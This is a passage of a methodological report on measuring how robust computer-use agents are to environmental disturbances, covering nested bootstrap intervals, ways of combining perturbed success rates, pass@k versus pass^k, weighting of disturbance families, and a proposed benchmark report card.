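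The bootstrap calculates such margins from the data. A program draws a new sample from the results at random, with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the new sample's score, repeats both steps many times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the scores.

DigiWorld's results are nested: each app contains scenarios, each scenario has several configurations and each configuration has several runs. D'Oro and colleagues therefore resample at every level below the app:

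1. Within each app, draw as many scenarios as it has, with replacement.
2. Within each scenario drawn, do the same for each axis that varies, such as the data profiles and the themes.
3. Within each resulting configuration, draw the runs with replacement.
4. Average the results within each app, then average the apps, so that an app with many scenarios doesn't count for more.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores.

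The 15 apps are never resampled because they were chosen deliberately. The interval therefore applies only to those apps, not to phone apps in general.

The margin of error depends on whether the program resamples the scenarios as well as the runs. Suppose an app has eight scenarios, and the agent always solves four of them and never solves the other four. If the program resamples only the runs, every new sample scores exactly 50% and the margin is zero. If it also resamples the scenarios, the mix of easy and hard ones varies, and the interval is about 13% to 88%. For the average of fifteen such apps, the interval is about 41% to 59%.

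In a second simulation, again based on DigiWorld's results, the team checked how often each version of the bootstrap contained the true score of the whole suite:

| Levels resampled | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Each simulated suite had 15 apps with eight scenarios, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration. The team simulated 200 experiments, so the 95% figure is uncertain by about 3 percentage points.

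The simpler method, which resamples only the runs, does worse when the scenarios differ more. In the main simulation, the scenarios' success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points within an app. When D'Oro and colleagues reduced this to 8 points, the simpler method gave 60% coverage. The full method gave 100%, but its intervals were five times as wide, which was wider than necessary. The extra width is justified when scenarios vary as much as DigiWorld's.

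The team also estimated the harm from overconfident intervals by imagining a user who picks a model for each app whenever one model looks significantly better. The expected loss for an app is the probability of picking the worse model multiplied by the true gap in success. Using the full bootstrap reduced the total loss across apps from 9.8% to 6.0%, because it showed no significant difference on three apps where the ranking was uncertain. The calculation counts no loss in such cases, although a user who needs a model for those apps still has to pick one and may pick the worse one.

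For a perturbation suite, the bootstrap should keep each task's clean and perturbed runs paired. Each resample draws tasks together with all their runs, resamples the runs within each condition, and computes the difference between the two scores. If the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero, the perturbation probably had an effect. This is better than checking whether the two conditions' intervals overlap, which is partly how D'Oro and colleagues compare models, because intervals can overlap even when one condition is worse on nearly every task. If each repetition uses a different placement of the perturbation, resampling the runs also covers the variation between placements.

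The nested structure also affects how to divide a limited budget between more tasks and more repeats. Suppose the budget covers 300 clean and 300 perturbed runs, 15% of tasks change result by chance between runs, and the perturbation's true effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. Running 300 tasks once in each condition gives a margin of error of about 4.9 points, while running 100 tasks three times gives about 5.9. Adding tasks therefore measures the average drop more precisely than repeating them. Estimating pass^3 still takes at least three runs of each task used, so a suite could run every task once and a random subset at least three times.

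## Combining the results into a robustness score

AgentHijack reports ten success rates for each agent, one from clean runs and nine from perturbed runs. People comparing agents usually want fewer numbers, but the ranking can depend on how the rates are combined. In the formulas below, S₀ is the success rate in clean runs, Sᵢ is the success rate under perturbation i, and wᵢ is the weight of that perturbation. The weights add up to 1.

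| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed success | P = Σ wᵢSᵢ | Share of tasks completed under disturbance |
| Absolute drop | S₀ − P | Extra failures per 100 tasks, with success in percent |
| Relative drop | (S₀ − P) / S₀ | Net share of the clean successes lost |
| Worst family | Lowest average success in any family | Performance where the agent is weakest |
| Area under the curve | (1/m) ∫ S(s) ds, from s = 0 to m | Average success over all strengths s up to a maximum m |

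### Three agents, two winners

The three UI-TARS models in AgentHijack show how the scores can disagree. With equal weights for all nine disturbances, the results of Sun and colleagues give:

| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-7B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 24.21% | 22.38% | 16.20% |
| Perturbed success | 18.13% | 16.36% | 12.80% |
| Absolute drop | 6.08 points | 6.02 points | 3.40 points |
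| Relative drop | 25.1% | 26.9% | 21.0% |
| Worst disturbance | 10.28% (pop-up) | 9.42% (locked screen) | 8.31% (locked screen) |

The AgentHijack project page gives a drop of only 5.47 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B because it uses the published average of 18.74%, which includes the clean column. Since one of the ten columns is clean, this method understates every model's drop by exactly a tenth. The correct drop for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is 6.08 points, or a quarter of its success rate in the clean column.

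Someone choosing one of these agents for an untidy computer should look at perturbed success, which favours UI-TARS-1.5-7B. UI-TARS-7B-DPO has the smallest relative drop of the nine existing models, but under disturbance it completes about five fewer tasks per hundred than UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Relative drop is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new version resists disturbance better or is simply better at the tasks. Absolute drop helps estimate how many extra failures people will have to fix.

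RealGUINoise has a similar split between Self-Operating Computer, the most successful agent under noise, and OpenManus, which had the smallest relative drop.

The difference in relative drop between UI-TARS-1.5-7B and UI-TARS-7B-DPO could easily be chance. If 55 of the 369 tasks change result between runs, as estimated earlier, the relative drop of UI-TARS-1.5-7B has a 95% margin of about 9 points, more than twice the difference between the two models. Most of that uncertainty comes from the clean score, which seems to rest on a single run of each task, while the perturbed average combines nine runs. A suite should therefore repeat the clean condition more often than any one disturbance. If it compares each of nine disturbances with the clean condition, a good split is about three times as many clean runs as runs of each disturbance.

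The worst family's measured score tends to be too low, because a family is more likely to rank last if its runs went badly by chance. Even if all nine families of disturbances were equally harmful, the lowest measured score would be about 2 points below the true level on average. To avoid this bias, the designer can identify the worst family from half of the runs and measure its score on the other half.

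### When the clean score is close to zero

Relative drop divides by clean success, so a small error in a low clean score changes it a lot. GLM-4.5V scored 4.24% on clean desktops and 2.92% on average under disturbance, a relative drop of 31%. Two more clean successes would raise that drop to 39%, and two fewer would lower it to 21%. The same changes would keep UI-TARS-1.5-7B's relative drop between 23% and 27%.

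Absolute drop has the opposite problem. It favors weak agents, because an agent can't lose more points than it started with. GLM-4.5V lost only 1.32 points, less than any UI-TARS model, and an agent that solved no tasks would lose no points.

Even a useless agent may score above zero. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, so a script that declares every task impossible would score about 8% with or without disturbance. Its relative drop would be zero, smaller than that of any real agent in AgentHijack. Reporting the possible and impossible tasks separately removes this artefact. A suite should also set a minimum clean score, say 20%, and not publish relative drops for agents below it.

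### How ImageNet-C handled the same problem

To combine the results for ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each classifier with AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. For a classifier f, a corruption c and an error rate E at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a classifier's error divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. The division keeps a corruption that is hard for every classifier from dominating the average.

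They also defined a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from every term in the numerator and denominator. ResNet-50, a newer network, had an mCE of 76.7, so it made far fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet. But by the relative measure, robustness had declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet, so most of the progress on corrupted images came from better recognition in general.

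Both formulas work for computer-use agents. With UI-TARS-7B-DPO as the reference, UI-TARS-1.5-7B has an mCE of about 94, slightly better than the reference, and a relative mCE of about 177, much worse. The relative figure is fragile because a difference of a few tasks can produce a large ratio. With subtitles, UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost 1.46 points and the reference lost 0.61, or about five tasks against two, which enters the average as a ratio of 2.4.

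The ordinary mCE is also insensitive to differences in success rate when agents fail most tasks. With pop-ups, UI-TARS-1.5-7B has 21% fewer successes than the reference but only 3% more errors, so the difference barely affects its score. Using a reference agent makes sense once several agents have high success rates and the suite has enough runs to measure the reference precisely.

### The strength scale and the area under the curve

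A suite that tests several strengths can plot success against strength and calculate the area under the curve. The usual method joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Take two invented agents tested with the distractor window described earlier, which covers 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the task window:

| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% | Area, levels evenly spaced | Area, spaced by overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
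| Agent A | 60% | 56% | 50% | 20% | 48.7 | 45.3 |
| Agent B | 60% | 48% | 44% | 40% | 47.3 | 46.0 |

Agent A wins if the designer numbers the levels 0 to 3 and spaces them evenly, but Agent B wins if the horizontal axis shows the actual overlap, because the stretch from 50% to 100% then makes up half of the area. Neither choice is wrong, and many families have no natural scale. For example, going from a failure probability of 0.1 to 0.2 isn't obviously as big a step as going from 0.2 to 0.3.

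The curve is more useful than the area under it. If this window usually covers less than half of the task window on a user's computer, Agent A is the better choice. The area is still useful for comparing versions of one agent on a fixed set of levels, as long as the designer chose their spacing beforehand.

### The environment robustness measure

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* defines environment robustness as

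R = min(perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy, 1).

R is 1 minus the relative drop, with any improvement counted as no change. For the three UI-TARS models, R would be 0.75, 0.73 and 0.79.

The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks where agents mainly call tools rather than click. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks in which an earlier review had found no errors. They defined three perturbation strengths and used the medium one. In τ-bench, this perturbation renames fields, changes formats and wraps the reply in an extra layer, so "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM. The program translates the agent's renamed parameters back before making the call, so the task stays the same.

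Most models scored near 1 on τ-bench and fairly high on GAIA. Rewording the user's instruction produced much larger differences between models. The researchers attribute the high scores partly to their choice of perturbations, which leaves out changes such as a new API version or a reorganised database. The results therefore can't show that current agents cope with changed environments in general, let alone with changed screens.

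The GAIA version also alters the question. In the published example, "What is the population of Paris in 2024-01-15?" becomes "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you." By the definition used here, that changes the instruction, and only the changes to search results and other tool outputs are perturbations of the environment.

Capping the ratio at 1 also biases R downward in small tests. Suppose a perturbation has no effect, but chance moves the ratio up or down with a standard deviation of 0.10. The cap lowers every ratio above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average R is about 0.96 instead of 1. Publishing the uncapped ratio with an interval avoids this. It also shows when the default setting is the unusual one, as may have been the case for GPT-4o, which scored lower in the default version of OpenApps than in any other.

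### How the success measure changes the verdict

All these scores depend on what counts as success. Suppose an agent solves every task with probability 0.6 on a clean desktop and 0.4 under disturbance. On a single attempt, the relative drop is 33%. Pass@3 falls from 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 to 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, a drop of 16%. Pass^3 falls from 0.6³ = 0.216 to 0.4³ = 0.064, a drop of 70%.

The three figures differ this much because each task is a gamble for this agent. Compare it with an agent that always solves some tasks and never solves the others:

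| | Clean | Perturbed | Drop on one attempt | Drop in pass@3 | Drop in pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C, same chance on every task | 60% | 40% | 33% | 16% | 70% |
| Agent D, always or never | 60% | 45% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Agent C looks more robust by pass@3, and Agent D by the other two measures. For a single agent, if pass@3 falls about as far as pass^3, the disturbance has probably left it unable to do some tasks. If pass^3 falls much further than pass@3, the agent can often still do the tasks, but less reliably.

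Pass@k also makes strong agents look robust. An agent whose single-attempt success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 loses a third of its successes, as does one that falls from 0.3 to 0.2. But the first agent's pass@3 falls by only 6%, while the second's falls by 26%. This may have affected RealGUINoise, where pass@3 dropped by 16.6% for Self-Operating Computer and 42.9% for WebVoyager. If each agent's chance of success were the same across all tasks, their single-attempt drops would be about 28% and 46%, so the gap would shrink from 26 points to 18.

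Pass@k is meant to separate inability from bad luck. Wu and colleagues chose three attempts to allow for randomness, and in their pilot study that was enough to capture the successful clean runs. Under noise, three may be too few. An agent with a 40% chance of success on each attempt fails all three 22% of the time, so a score of zero is weak evidence that it can't do the task. Best-of-three scoring matches real use when failed attempts are harmless and users can easily recognise a good result, as when they ask an agent to find a particular photo.

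Computer use rarely works this way. As D'Oro and colleagues point out, a later success can't undo the damage from a failed attempt. Pass@k also gives credit for a success that the user may be unable to tell apart from the failures.

Pass^k suits unattended work better, but it quickly approaches zero. At 0.064, the agent would solve only about six of 100 tasks every time, too few for a reliable ratio. The best main measure is therefore success on one attempt, with pass^3 reported beside it wherever the clean value is high enough. Pass@3 belongs in the analysis of failures.

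Consistency cannot replace any of these. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs. The score is 0.04 at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, so Agent C's loss would not change it. A disturbance that cut p to 0.1 would raise the score to 0.64, because the agent would fail more consistently.

### Equal weight by disturbance or by family

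With equal weight for each disturbance, a family counts for more the more variants the designer happened to write. Sun and colleagues have five visual disruptors, two unexpected operations and two environment errors, so the visual family gets 56% of the weight. Averaging within each family first gives it a third:

| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-7B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual disruptors | 17.46% | 17.69% | 13.19% |
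| Unexpected operations | 21.69% | 14.82% | 13.79% |
| Environment errors | 16.25% | 14.59% | 10.82% |
| Average of the three families | 18.47% | 15.70% | 12.60% |
| Relative drop | 23.7% | 29.9% | 22.2% |

The models rank in the same order, but the gaps between them change. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's lead over UI-TARS-72B-DPO in perturbed success grows from 1.8 to 2.8 points, and its relative drop is now close to UI-TARS-7B-DPO's.

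UI-TARS-1.5-7B beats UI-TARS-7B-DPO in all three families, so no set of family weights could reverse their order on perturbed success. It is worth checking whether one agent leads in every family before arguing about weights. But a family's average can hide a reversal within the family. For example, UI-TARS-7B-DPO does better with pop-ups alone.

Which family is worst also depends on how the disturbances are grouped. Grouping them by point of entry moves the extra application from the visual family to the one with the blocked network and the locked screen. The worst family for UI-TARS-1.5-7B then shifts from environment errors to changes in the observation, at 17.0%, and the worst for UI-TARS-72B-DPO becomes unexpected operations.

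Weighting each perturbation family equally is a reasonable default, provided the designer fixes the families before testing. Equal weighting prevents pop-ups from dominating the score just because the suite includes ten kinds of them.

### Weighting by frequency

A user who wants to predict how often an agent will succeed needs weights based on how often each disturbance occurs. The clean condition also needs a weight, because many tasks run without any disturbance. Hendrycks and Dietterich included real-world frequency in their definition of corruption robustness, but their published score weights all 15 corruptions equally.

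Almost no data exist for such weights. Traditional reliability engineering relies on an operational profile, which describes the demands a system meets in use and how often they occur. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that agents have no agreed profile, since they can meet almost any website, tool or instruction. No published measurements support D-GARA's shares for its five categories of interruption.

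Companies could collect the missing data by logging dialogs, failed page loads and changes of window focus on ordinary work computers, with the users' consent. They would also need to record how long tasks take. A pop-up that arrives at random once every two hours on average affects about 8% of ten-minute tasks but 39% of one-hour tasks.

Until then, a designer can calculate how common a disturbance would have to be to change the choice of agent. Suppose a share q of tasks involves AgentHijack's pop-up and the rest run undisturbed. The expected success rates in percent are

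UI-TARS-1.5-7B: 24.21 − 13.93q

UI-TARS-72B-DPO: 22.38 − 6.87q.

They are equal at q = 0.26, so UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the better choice if fewer than about a quarter of tasks involve the pop-up, and UI-TARS-72B-DPO if more do. Users often know which side of such a threshold they are on without exact data. Here the real share is almost certainly below the threshold, because AgentHijack appears to draw its pop-up on every screenshot, which real notifications rarely do.

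Each perturbation's weight should reflect how much damage it can do as well as how often it occurs. It may be rare for a server to report that a change was saved when it wasn't, but that error can do much more damage than a daily notification.

### One number or several

There are good reasons to publish a single main score. If a suite publishes ten numbers and no main one, each developer can advertise whichever looks best. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard test partly to prevent this kind of cherry-picking, as well as moving goalposts. A fixed score also makes it easy to track progress over several years.

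But a single robustness score combines how much the agent can do with how much of that it loses when the environment changes, and users need to know these separately. UI-TARS-7B-DPO would come first of the three in one ranking and last in another. A single score also hides specific weaknesses that a user might be able to avoid, for example by turning off notifications.

The best compromise is to name one main result in advance, perturbed success with equal weight for each family, and always print clean success next to it. The rest belongs in a short report card. The last column below fills it in for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, as far as AgentHijack's published results allow:

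| Entry | What to report | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | One attempt per task, with interval | 24.2% (20% to 29%, assuming one run) |
| Perturbed success | Equal weight by family, with interval | 18.5%, no interval published |
| Change | Difference in points, with a paired interval | −5.7 points, no interval published |
| Family profile | Success in every family | Visual 17.5%, operations 21.7%, environment 16.3% |
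| Worst family | Chosen on half of the runs, measured on the rest | Environment errors, without separate runs |
| Worst disturbance | Name and success rate | Pop-up, 10.3% |
| Strength | Success at each level | Charts for four of the nine disturbances |
| Dependability | pass^3, clean and perturbed | Not reported |
| Effort | Extra steps on tasks solved both ways | Not reported |
| Safety | Unsafe runs and their severity, clean and perturbed | Not measured |

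The card should also name the model version, test date, suite release and step limit. The intervals should come from methods that keep each task's clean and perturbed runs together, as described in the previous section. Measures such as RealGUINoise's Action Difference Rate and OpenApps' deviation ratio can help explain a result, but they don't show whether the agent did better or worse.

Safety should be reported separately because an average can hide rare but severe failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall score for this reason, giving the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

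The paper's separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Even this score can mislead, because an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 20% of runs scores 0.95, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 5%. The first agent might put files in the wrong folder, while the second might permanently delete them. The report card should therefore list the number of violations at each level of severity and describe every serious one.
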